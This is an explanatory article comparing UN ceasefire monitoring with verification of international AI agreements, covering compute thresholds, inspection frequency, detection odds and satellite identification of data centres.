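# UN ceasefire monitoring as a precedent for verifying international AI agreements

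## Ceasefire monitoring and AI agreements: the basic ideas

Ceasefire monitoring means checking whether the parties to an armed conflict are keeping an agreement to stop fighting. The United Nations has done this since 1948, at first with unarmed officers on patrol and later also with cameras, aircraft and drones. An AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit, or set conditions on, the development or use of artificial intelligence systems. Like warring armies, governments that signed one would want proof that the other side was keeping its word, but would not want to give outsiders access to their own most sensitive sites.

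### What a ceasefire agreement contains

There is no generally accepted definition of a ceasefire, and the parties to each negotiation decide what the term covers. The UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs' *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022) says that a ceasefire can be expected to have a formal written text that states its purpose, the date and hour it takes effect, the area it covers, and the activities it permits and prohibits. The agreement should also include a procedure for checking compliance or, where elaborate checking is not feasible, at least a way to coordinate and settle disputes.

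The prohibitions can be specific. In Western Sahara, a 1991 military agreement sets out zones on either side of the sand wall that separates Morocco from the Polisario Front, the movement contesting its control of the territory. Armed forces may not enter a buffer strip five kilometres wide. In a restricted area of 30 kilometres, they may not fire weapons, bring in reinforcements or fly military aircraft. Beyond that, most routine military activity is allowed, but neither side may lay new minefields or hold exercises without telling the UN mission first. An observer who sees a soldier in the buffer strip has seen a violation, but farther out the observer has to learn what the soldier is doing and whether his commanders gave notice.

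### Monitoring, verification and investigation

Negotiators use terms such as "monitoring" and "verification" loosely, and the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs advises them to agree on definitions before they sign. In the department's usage, monitoring means tracking compliance, continuously or at intervals, through human observers, technical devices and reports from other sources. Verification means checking whether a reported incident happened, or whether a party did what it claims, and whether the conduct fits the agreement. Investigation is a part of verification that examines the circumstances of a confirmed event. It may also seek to establish who was responsible, which is called attribution.

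Suppose that observers at a post hear an explosion at night and log it, which is monitoring. In the morning a team drives out and verifies that a shell landed inside the buffer strip by finding a fresh crater there. Specialists then investigate who fired it by measuring the crater, working out the direction of fire and asking which unit held the ground it came from. They may or may not be able to identify the unit responsible.

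Each step requires more of the parties than the last. Monitoring can take a reduced, passive form, with monitors collecting information they have little or no means of confirming. Early ceasefires often get no further than this because trust is low and teams cannot move freely. Verification and investigation require unhindered access and guarantees of safety. Investigators also need forensic skill and work confidentially. They usually pass their results to an oversight body, which decides on culpability.

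Other writers define monitoring and verification differently. *Ceasefire monitoring* (Buchanan, Clayton and Ramsbotham, 2021) defines a verification body as one with additional powers to investigate alleged violations and in some cases punish them. It also notes that monitoring and verification can exist separately. The Philippines had only monitoring, and Northern Ireland had only verification.

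The AI literature uses "verification" even more broadly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses "verify" to mean that nations could detect non-compliance, so satellite pictures and tips from insiders both count as verification methods. The UN would call much of this monitoring. A satellite may show a large, hot building, but somebody still has to find out what is inside it. The UN's narrower usage is worth keeping for AI because it helps prevent an observation from being mistaken for a finding about compliance.

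### From truce observers to sensors

The Security Council created the first mission, the UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO), on 29 May 1948, during the first Arab–Israeli war. Some 70 military observers, mainly American and Belgian, and 50 UN guards began arriving the next month, all unarmed (UN News, *From a first mission of 120 unarmed men*, 2015). In January 1949 the UN sent observers to Kashmir to watch the ceasefire between India and Pakistan. Both missions were still operating 75 years later (UN News, 2024).

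*Keeping watch* (Dorn, 2011) treats such observer missions as the oldest of four types of UN peace operation. The next type appeared in 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had invaded Egypt, when the UN sent about 5,000 armed troops to the Sinai to keep the two sides apart. The UN mission in Cyprus, which dates from 1964, still watches a buffer zone. After the Cold War, the UN worked more often inside countries than between them, and its monitors also covered elections, policing and human rights. The UN governed a few territories outright for a time. By 2024, it had deployed 72 peacekeeping operations and 52 field-based political missions in more than 50 countries, according to *The Future of Peacekeeping, New Models, and Related Capabilities* (Wane, Williams and Kihara-Hunt, 2024).

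Equipment changed much more slowly than mandates. For decades the UN relied on patrols, observation posts, checkpoints and occasional reconnaissance flights. Dorn (2011) found that the UN had remote-controlled cameras monitoring hotspots in only one place, Nicosia. The UN launched its first drones in December 2013, at Goma in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Outside the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used acoustic sensors and drones in Ukraine. The UN therefore has long experience with human observers but fairly little with most of the devices an AI inspectorate would want.

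### The three principles of peacekeeping

UN missions work under three principles, which the United Nations, in *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2024), teaches to its personnel before they deploy.

Consent means that the main parties to the conflict, or at least the host government, agree to the mission's presence. If the Security Council acts without consent, it is typically engaged in peace enforcement, a different undertaking. A party can also withdraw its consent. Mali's transitional government did so in 2023, and the Council ended its ten-year mission there. Even after a party signs an agreement, a local commander may block a road that his capital has declared open. Wane and colleagues therefore put less weight on a host state's legal consent than on its willingness to keep cooperating when problems arise.

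Impartiality means treating all parties even-handedly, which is different from neutrality. The UN's trainers compare a mission to a referee, who penalises whichever side breaks the rules. Monitors who report ten violations by one army and two by the other are impartial if they applied the same standard to both, though the first army may be hard to convince. The UN warns that a mission that doesn't apply this principle rigorously may lose its credibility and, with it, the consent it needs to stay in the country.

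The last principle forbids force except in self-defence and in defence of the mandate. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General who designed the 1956 force, allowed self-defence only. The UN added defence of the mandate later, and many missions may now also use force to protect civilians. Even so, peacekeeping is not a means of forcing a government or an army to comply. An observer who finds tanks in a buffer zone reports them. Buchanan and colleagues explain that a separate body then decides whether the incident was a violation and whether to respond.

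### What an AI agreement might restrict

Developers create most advanced AI systems through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months. The chips adjust the numbers that make up a model until it performs well on a very large body of data. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The chips sit in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Specialists call processing power compute and measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP.

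Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the largest training runs have grown since. A chip performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to reach 10<sup>25</sup>, while ten thousand such chips would need about 29 days. At a kilowatt or more each, those ten thousand chips would draw at least ten megawatts throughout.

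An AI agreement could forbid training runs above a FLOP threshold or without a licence, and cap the size or internal networking of data centres. Wasil and colleagues discuss all of these restrictions, along with rules on particular training data or algorithms. An agreement could also target dangerous capabilities, for instance by banning any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Or it could prohibit certain uses, such as letting a model choose military targets without a human decision.

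A ban on dangerous capabilities comes closest to addressing what worries people, but it is very hard to check. A capability becomes apparent only when someone tests for it, the model that has it is a file that people can copy, and a prohibited use may look like any other computing from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that rules would ideally ban dangerous development and deployment directly, but that people understand the dangers too poorly for this to be workable at present. It therefore falls back on a proxy, checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Large numbers of chips are easier to detect because they take up floor space, give off heat and use a lot of electricity.

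Inspectors check compliance in two stages. They first exclude compute that could not support a large training run, such as personal computers, which spares most owners any burden. They then check that operators of the remaining compute are not using it for prohibited training. Checking what a set of chips is computing, or has computed, against what its operator declared is called workload verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that states would also need assurance that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

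A rule about chips can ban possessing them or ban certain uses of them, much as the zones in Western Sahara either ban soldiers or restrict what they do. The notes to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), set out both options. A ban on possession would be simpler to check, but the same chips run AI services that people legitimately use. The draft therefore allows for limits on how chips operate, including how fast they can exchange data, so that inspectors can tell permitted inference from prohibited training.

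The threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger because it would allow dangerous models trained below it and prohibit harmless ones trained above it. It would also need regular revision, because better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations.

### From rule to institution

The table divides a working system for checking an agreement into six parts, since a good rule and a good sensor are not enough on their own. The ceasefire entries describe common practice, and the AI entries are examples of what an equivalent might look like.

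| Part | Question | In a ceasefire | In an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | What did the parties promise? | No troops in a buffer strip | No training run above a FLOP threshold |
| Observation | What can monitors notice? | Troop movements, gunfire, new trenches | Heat, power use, shipments of chips |
| Access | Where may they go, and with what equipment? | Roads, barracks, weapons stores | Data centres, chip factories, developers' offices |
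| Finding | What happened, and who was responsible? | A shell landed, and a particular unit fired it | A prohibited run took place, and a particular operator ordered it |
| Response | What happens next? | A protest, talks between the parties, a report to the Security Council | Consultation, further inspection, loss of access to chips |
| Institution | Who does the work and answers for it? | A UN mission with a mandate | An existing agency or a new one |

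The parts depend on one another, and most of all on access. Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, for which the state must let inspectors in. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips themselves, need prior agreement on how manufacturers build the hardware.

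### Why compare AI agreements with ceasefires

Writers on AI verification borrow more often from arms control than from ceasefire monitoring. Wasil and colleagues cite the satellite imagery that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check states' reports about their nuclear activities. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites START I, under which Washington and Moscow shared nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Ceasefires are a less obvious model, but three of their features make them a useful one.

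The parties to a ceasefire are hostile, and were often shooting at each other days before the monitors arrived. A mission has to function while each side expects the other to cheat, which is also the sensible assumption for rivals in AI. Monitors need the parties' permission to enter, so everything they learn on the ground depends on an agreement that either side can reopen. No court compels compliance. Ceasefire agreements have no automatic legal status, and the UN Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs concludes that nothing beyond the parties' own political will firmly guarantees implementation. An AI treaty would probably be legally binding, but the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

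Some evidence suggests that monitoring helps under these conditions. Buchanan and colleagues report that monitored ceasefires last significantly longer than others, in wars both between and within states. Part of that difference may come from selection, since parties that already mean to stop fighting are more likely to let monitors in. Buchanan and colleagues also observe that monitoring is least likely to work in volatile places, where it is most needed.

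The comparison also has gaps. A prohibited training run is harder to detect than shellfire, which is loud and leaves craters, because it can take place on the same chips, in the same building, as permitted work. The balance of power also differs. Hammarskjöld kept the five permanent members of the Security Council out of his 1956 force to keep their rivalries from compromising it. An AI agreement worth having would need to bind two of those members, the United States and China, so monitors would need access to states that can veto any Security Council resolution against them.

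## Defining a violation and deciding how many can be missed

Nobody can check whether an army is acting in good faith, so ceasefire negotiators write terms that specify distances, places, types of weapon and dates. The Minsk agreement of February 2015, which the OSCE rather than the UN monitored in eastern Ukraine, required both sides to pull back artillery of 100 millimetres calibre or more to create a zone at least 50 kilometres wide between the guns. They had to start by the second day of the ceasefire and finish within 14 days. A 122-millimetre howitzer inside that zone on day 15 was therefore a violation, whatever its crew intended.

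### Sudan in 2005 and Gaza in 2025

Rules this precise make agreements long. Laurie Nathan, a scholar of mediation, notes in The Global Observatory's *Achieving a Genuine Ceasefire in Gaza* (2025) that the ceasefire provisions of the 2005 Comprehensive Peace Agreement between Sudan's government and the southern rebels ran to over 15 pages. The agreement listed eleven functions for a political commission on which both sides sat and sixteen more for the commission's military committee. In Darfur, a separate Sudanese conflict where Nathan was an African Union mediator, an essential task was to mark on maps where each side's forces stood and where they would move once the ceasefire began.

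The 20-point plan for Gaza that the Security Council endorsed in November 2025 includes little about what counts as a violation or how many can be missed. After the ceasefire began on 10 October, Israeli forces pulled back to a "yellow line" that left them in control of about half the territory. Israel drew the line alone, and the line's position is uncertain in some places. Israeli forces killed dozens of residents who crossed or approached it, including people trying to return home.

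By early December, the Government Media Office in Gaza had counted nearly 600 Israeli violations of the ceasefire. Israel's military counted at least 18 by Hamas and its allies in the first four weeks. The two totals cannot be compared, because each side was counting the other's breaches over a different period and they had not agreed on what counted as a violation. When an Israeli drone struck central Gaza in late October, the US Secretary of State said that it was not a violation, although the plan provided for the suspension of all military operations. These disputes arose partly because the plan lacked a joint commission and Hamas had never agreed to disarm. But the plan was also vague, and a monitor sent to Gaza with only its text would have struggled to tell which side of the withdrawal line a body lay on.

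### Numbers an AI inspector could check

A rule like "do not build dangerous AI" is as hard to check as "stop fighting". In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum paper, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how governments could turn such goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, an inspector can at least try to disprove the claim, from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that a given set of chips is running only inference and no training.

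The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting work towards superintelligence, wrote the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft defines most of its obligations in numbers. It measures hardware in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip rated at 990 trillion operations a second.

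| Activity | Limit in the MIRI draft | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Report in advance, with code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Entry in a register within 120 days, updates at least every 90 days, monitoring |
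| Moving AI chips | Any planned transfer | 14 days' notice and prior approval |

People may try to get round any numerical limit, and several of the draft's definitions are meant to prevent that. Developers can train with less precise arithmetic, so the draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher. A cluster includes chips that share a building, chips in separate machines that exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, and chips that work together on one job. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. As with the howitzer in Ukraine, inspectors would not have to prove a motive.

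The limits on hardware and training also complement each other. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s could reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small, unregistered cluster could therefore stray into the range that requires approval, but would find it impractical to complete a prohibited run. No sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and the draft leaves a precise definition to an annex that has not been written.

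A register lists chips but does not show what they are used for, so the draft also requires operators to declare their workloads and lets inspectors rerun some of them to check the declarations. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly says that developers' reports on their own models under national rules do not replace outside verification.

A milder agreement could allow large training runs and forbid only secret ones. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a US–Chinese deal under which each side declares any run above a set size in advance and accepts monitoring of it. The violation is then an undeclared run. Each government gives up the chance to surprise the other but keeps the right to build what it likes, so the deal may be easier to defend to a domestic audience.

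### What compute limits leave out

A FLOP threshold is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take less than 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> in three years. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven.

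MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well, which again means monitoring things that are hard to count. A new training method can begin as a few lines of code or a conversation. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and on the fact that few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, can do such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking such restrictions, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations or chips. None is likely to give a measure as clear as a FLOP count.

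Compute limits also do little about models that already exist. MIRI estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. The ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training would prevent large modifications to these models but not their use. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that people need only consumer hardware to run a copy of a finished model. Small models, such as a vision system that guides a terrorist's drone, can also be dangerous. Rules on AI-enabled weapons would address that kind of use directly, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to verifying compliance with them.

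*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests a different threshold, defined as the point at which automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks, and slowing the riskiest work once a company passes it. That would again depend on testing for capabilities, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still describes as a difficult problem. But if an agreement limited only compute, an inspector could confirm that a country had respected every limit in the table even as its models became more dangerous each year.

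### How fast a violation can happen

Even a well-defined violation is useful only if somebody can catch it in time. Take the ten thousand chips that need about 29 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and put them in one data centre. Each is capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but spends much of its time waiting for data, so the calculation assumes 40% of that speed. In one day they perform

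10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

An inspector who visits every 90 days could miss the whole run. An operator who knows the schedule could start the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one, leaving plenty of time to move the model elsewhere and return the chips to ordinary work. Even if the start date is random, a visit has only about a one-in-three chance of falling during the run. To be sure of arriving in time, inspectors would have to come at least every 29 days. For MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>, they would have to come every three days, so the draft requires continuous on-site verification.

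Inspectors can come less often if the chips keep records. Shavit proposes that each chip occasionally log a fingerprint of the model in its memory, so that an inspector could find evidence of a run after it had ended. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which an operator records what its chips have done and shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a violation.

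The example shows how demanding that would be. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips have 21.6 million chip-hours available, and the run to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP uses about 6.9 million of them, or 32%. An operator who can prove how more than 68% of the chip-hours were used has ruled out that run. A run to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP needs only 3.2% of the chip-hours, so the operator would have to account for almost 97%. If the operator's engineers secretly achieved 60% of the chips' rated speed instead of 40%, the prohibited run would fit into a third fewer unaccounted chip-hours.

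### The odds of catching it

Suppose that one inspection has a probability *p* of detecting a violation. It misses with probability 1 − *p*. If the results are independent, *n* inspections all miss with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The same formula gives the chance of recording at least one of *n* separate violations when monitors notice each with probability *p*. In a fairly weak monitoring system, *p* might be 0.2. If an army committed 100 violations, monitors would record about 20 on average, and the chance that they would miss all 100 is about one in five billion. If a government carried out one secret training run, a single inspection would have a 20% chance of detecting it, and ten independent inspections would raise that chance to 89%.

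That is close to a standard that nuclear inspectors use. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards aim for a detection probability of about 90% when a state diverts a significant amount of material. But ten quarterly inspections take more than two years. The later ones help only if traces of the run survive that long, and by then the government may have been using the model for most of that time.

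Repeated inspections also produce more false alarms. If each visit has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest data centre, ten visits have an almost 10% chance of wrongly flagging it at least once. Among 500 honest data centres, inspectors would flag about 48. Each mistake could start a quarrel between governments that already distrust each other.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that visits are independent. Inspectors might, for example, have an even chance of knowing about the building where the run takes place. If each visit had a 40% chance of success when they knew about it and none when they didn't, the average for a single visit would still be 20%. But after ten visits the chance of detection would be only 50%, and a hundred more would barely change it, because inspectors who didn't know about the building would keep visiting the wrong ones.

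*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) reviews how well nuclear agreements detected cheating. The early IAEA system concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite regular inspections. Baker finds that the strongest later systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. However, there were only a few such attempts, and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

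Violations of a ceasefire are not fully independent either. If monitors stay indoors after dark, they will miss most of what happens at night, however often it happens. But a hundred violations usually involve different units, places and times of day, so monitors will probably see some of them, whereas a single training run may be hidden in only one place.

Inspectors can create some independence by choosing at random what to check. If 10,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips took part in a run and each kept a log, a random sample of 22 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Shavit's fuller version of this calculation allows for chips that happened to log nothing during the relevant period. He estimates that a 90% chance of catching a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, within 30 days of its end, would require about 232,000 chip inspections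 a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

The number of chips has grown since then. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Because the required sample grows in proportion to the stock, Shavit's method would now need about 470 inspectors, which is still affordable. The greater difficulty is that inspectors cannot sample chips that are missing from the register. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, but only 15% of the total to a specific facility. It was looking for large sites in public sources, and governments could surely find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

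### When one violation may be enough

Ceasefire monitoring can work with a low *p* because ceasefires can survive violations. Nathan writes that strong ceasefire arrangements are designed on the assumption that both deliberate and accidental violations will happen. Monitors who record 20 out of 100 violations have a rough picture of where they are occurring, and the parties can act on it. Even a minor violation can provoke retaliation and bring down the whole agreement, but there is usually time to respond.

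An AI agreement may not allow that time. MIRI's draft says that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone, anywhere, "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The problem exists even if one doesn't share MIRI's fears. Armies can still pull back after a shell lands in a buffer zone, but a government that has trained a prohibited model can copy the file to any number of places, and no inspector can be sure of finding every copy. This is the most serious objection to using ceasefires as a precedent, because ceasefire monitors have the most experience with frequent, visible breaches that both sides can survive.

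The strength of the objection depends partly on where negotiators set the limit. The buffer strip in Western Sahara is wide enough that a soldier who enters it has broken the rule well before he threatens anyone. MIRI chose its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a similar reason. Leading open models of 2025 used slightly more compute than that (DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>), and MIRI expects models trained below the limit with that year's methods to be safe. Someone who slightly exceeded it would probably get a model no more dangerous than those already in circulation. Shavit designs his system to catch runs of at least twice the limit, since a smaller excess may add little capability. A wide enough margin therefore makes the first small violation survivable, but it also forbids more harmless work and shrinks every year as training methods improve.

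Supporters of verification can also reply that a single training run involves many steps, each of which gives monitors another chance to notice something, even if the run itself lasts only a month. A government that wants a secret data centre has to obtain chips, build or convert a building, supply it with power and recruit engineers who will keep quiet. This argument is convincing for a country that starts with nothing, but much less so for one that already has large, legal data centres full of chips, because switching them to prohibited work may need little more than new software. MIRI concedes that a country with existing chips might break out quickly, whereas scrapping the chips and their supply chain could make breakout take a decade or more.

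Satellites also offer some reassurance, because Koopmanschap and Barten judge that they reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the data centre in the example. But a violator could use 2,500 chips for four months, or spread the work over several smaller sites. If the number of operations needed keeps falling threefold each year, in two years about 1,100 chips will be enough to produce the same capability in 29 days. MIRI thinks a cluster of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, is unsure about 1,000, and expects that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of declared data centres or the tracking of new chips does.

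The remaining hope is that several methods will fail for different reasons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had only a 30% chance of detecting a secret run and all were truly independent, together they would have an 88% chance. But some of them share weaknesses. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on somebody being willing to talk or unable to lie, so a government that staffs its project with a few loyal people weakens both. According to the same working paper, violators will probably be able to get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For now, the six layers may therefore be only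 about as effective as two independent ones.

However, detection does not have to be certain to deter. Shavit assumes a violator who will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. In a simple model, such a government compares what it gains if it succeeds with what it loses if it gets caught. At a 20% chance of detection, the loss has to be more than four times the gain to deter cheating. At 89%, a loss of about an eighth of the gain is enough. But if a government believes that one successful run would give it a lasting and decisive lead, almost no penalty will be large enough, and Daley doubts that the leading country would accept monitoring at all.

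### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over almost the same question in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

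An invented example shows why the number of inspections was hard to settle. Suppose that instruments left 35 unexplained tremors in a year and that one of them was a secret test. Inspecting three of the sites at random would find the test 9% of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 20% of the time. Good intelligence about where to look would improve both figures. No seismologist could have said whether the difference justified letting more foreigners with instruments look around Soviet territory. Daley calls each number of inspections a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

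The negotiators never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. MIRI cites this as a precedent for starting with what states can already verify. AI negotiators could likewise limit training on very large clusters first and leave small clusters, research and inference for later. But the gap in the 1963 treaty was large, and both countries moved their testing underground and continued it for more than 25 years.

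## Satellites and aircraft: what can be seen without access

Satellites can pass over a country without its government's consent, while ground monitors need permission to enter. Overhead images are therefore useful to a ceasefire mission when mines or a local commander block its patrols. They also cover distances that people cannot. The RAND study *Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025) puts the line between the two armies at about 3,300 kilometres. Based on the staffing of earlier missions, it estimates that monitoring the line with people alone could take roughly 330,000 peacekeepers, though it cautions that this may be a drastic overestimate.

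### From an order to a report

If a mission hears that an army has moved tanks into a zone it had agreed to leave, its staff can choose a place and order a satellite picture of it, which specialists call tasking. A UN mission can ask the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) to obtain the images. UNOSAT uses commercial satellites and has supported several ceasefire missions, according to Grand-Clément's 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*. Outsiders can check commercial pictures, which may make the parties more willing to trust them.

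Charap and colleagues report that operators with many satellites can now respond to a request within minutes or hours. But each satellite follows a fixed orbit and passes over a given place at a set time of day. An army that knows the timetable can hide its tanks until the satellite has passed, although this gets harder as the number of satellites grows. Even a dense constellation takes snapshots at irregular intervals rather than live video.

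Grand-Clément judges that a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres can be enough for ceasefire monitoring. At 50 centimetres, each pixel covers a square of ground half a metre wide. A tank seven metres long and three and a half metres wide fills about 14 by 7 pixels, while a standing soldier fills one or two. Cloud and trees can hide both from an ordinary camera. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but reading their images takes particular expertise.

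The analyst then compares the new picture with earlier ones of the same place to see what has changed. In 2011 the Satellite Sentinel Project, a humanitarian group, used satellite data to identify new roads under construction in Abyei, on the border between Sudan and South Sudan. Local eyewitnesses confirmed the finding. Because the roads were new, the finding helped to warn that armed forces were about to deploy there.

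The analyst also has to decide what a change means. A row of dark rectangles beside fresh tracks could be tanks, lorries or decoys. In a useful report, the analyst gives the place and time, describes what changed and states how confident they are. The mission can then send a patrol or raise the matter with the parties. Charap and colleagues see satellite images mainly as support for evidence from other sources. They also recommend using satellites on borders where the danger is a large build-up of troops, such as Ukraine's border with Belarus. Satellites have tracked such movements there before.

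### What the pictures cost

Commercial imagery costs roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The price depends on the area, resolution and supplier. In *Enabling Peace*, a study for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) expects a ceasefire in Ukraine to involve a front line of more than 1,000 kilometres and a buffer zone 15 kilometres wide, which comes to at least 15,000 square kilometres. At the lowest price, imaging that area once would cost about $225,000, and imaging it daily would cost about $82 million a year. At $300 per square kilometre, imaging it once would cost $4.5 million.

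A mission would therefore photograph selected places and rely on other sources to decide which ones. It would also have to pay for analysis as well as images. Satellites produce far more data than a small staff can examine, and Grand-Clément warns that technology may need more labour than its buyers expect.

Aircraft can fly beneath cloud, arrive at unpredictable times and stay over one place, but they need pilots, maintenance and usually somewhere to land. In Ukraine, the OSCE mission paid a contractor 17% of its 2016 budget to fly its long-range drones. The drones could work after dark, when about half of the violations the mission observed took place. Any aircraft needs permission to enter a country's airspace, so only satellites work strictly without access. Soldiers can also shoot aircraft down.

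### Who owns the satellite

In 2025 Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that US satellites and drones could monitor a ceasefire with Russia. The Global Observatory's *What Would It Take for a Ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine to Hold?* questions whether Russia would accept the United States as a neutral judge while it was supplying Ukraine with arms and intelligence. The arrangement also seemed to include no way to investigate an alleged violation on the ground.

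Russia would have reason to worry even if every picture were genuine. The owner of a satellite decides where to point it and which images to release. The United States could photograph Russian positions more often than Ukrainian ones, or publicize Russian violations sooner than Ukrainian ones. Pictures that prove Russia had withdrawn its guns would also show where it had put them. According to Kemp, the OSCE learned in Ukraine that the parties can easily perceive monitoring as intelligence gathering. He considers their consent vital even for satellite imagery. A government that can't stop a satellite from passing overhead can still refuse to cooperate with a mission that uses the pictures.

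Surveillance aircraft can sometimes be acceptable even when the country that owns them has a stake in the outcome. The United States flew reconnaissance missions over the Sinai for both Egypt and Israel in the 1970s and later lent U-2 aircraft to UN inspectors in Iraq. Still, Charap and colleagues argue that a third-party monitor needs sources of information independent of the parties. Russia and Ukraine already have plenty of drones and other sensors, but the monitor would use its own equipment to judge their claims.

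Kemp proposes digital watermarks to expose fake images, and safeguards to record who has handled the data. These measures would help against forgery but not against selective photography. To address that, the parties could agree in advance on which places to photograph and on what dates, and all receive every picture at the same time. Buying images from companies in several countries would also help, because a company's government may be able to stop it from selling.

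The United States and China would photograph each other's data centres with their own satellites whatever the terms of an AI agreement. But a government that accuses its rival using secret images has to choose between revealing how good its satellites are and asking others to take its word. An international body using commercial images could show its evidence openly. Those images would probably be less detailed than the best secret ones, but both governments could examine them.

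### How a data centre looks from above

Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and company statements to track large AI sites. According to its *Methodology*, it looks for a combination of features that distinguishes data centres from warehouses and factories. FAS says that analysts can identify similar features at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better.

| Visible feature | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
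|---|---|---|
| Large hall with a flat, pale roof | Room for many computers | Warehouses look similar, though they have lorries and loading bays around the edges |
| Cooling units with fans | How much heat the building has to get rid of | Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside |
| Rows of backup generators | Equipment that has to keep running in a power cut | Their capacity can be much lower than the site's peak demand |
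| Substation | A large connection to the electricity grid | In China and the Gulf it may be indoors |

The search for a site usually starts with information from another source, such as a news report, rather than with satellite images. Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county until it noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. It confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. An analyst who had no such report and had to search a whole country would have a much harder job.

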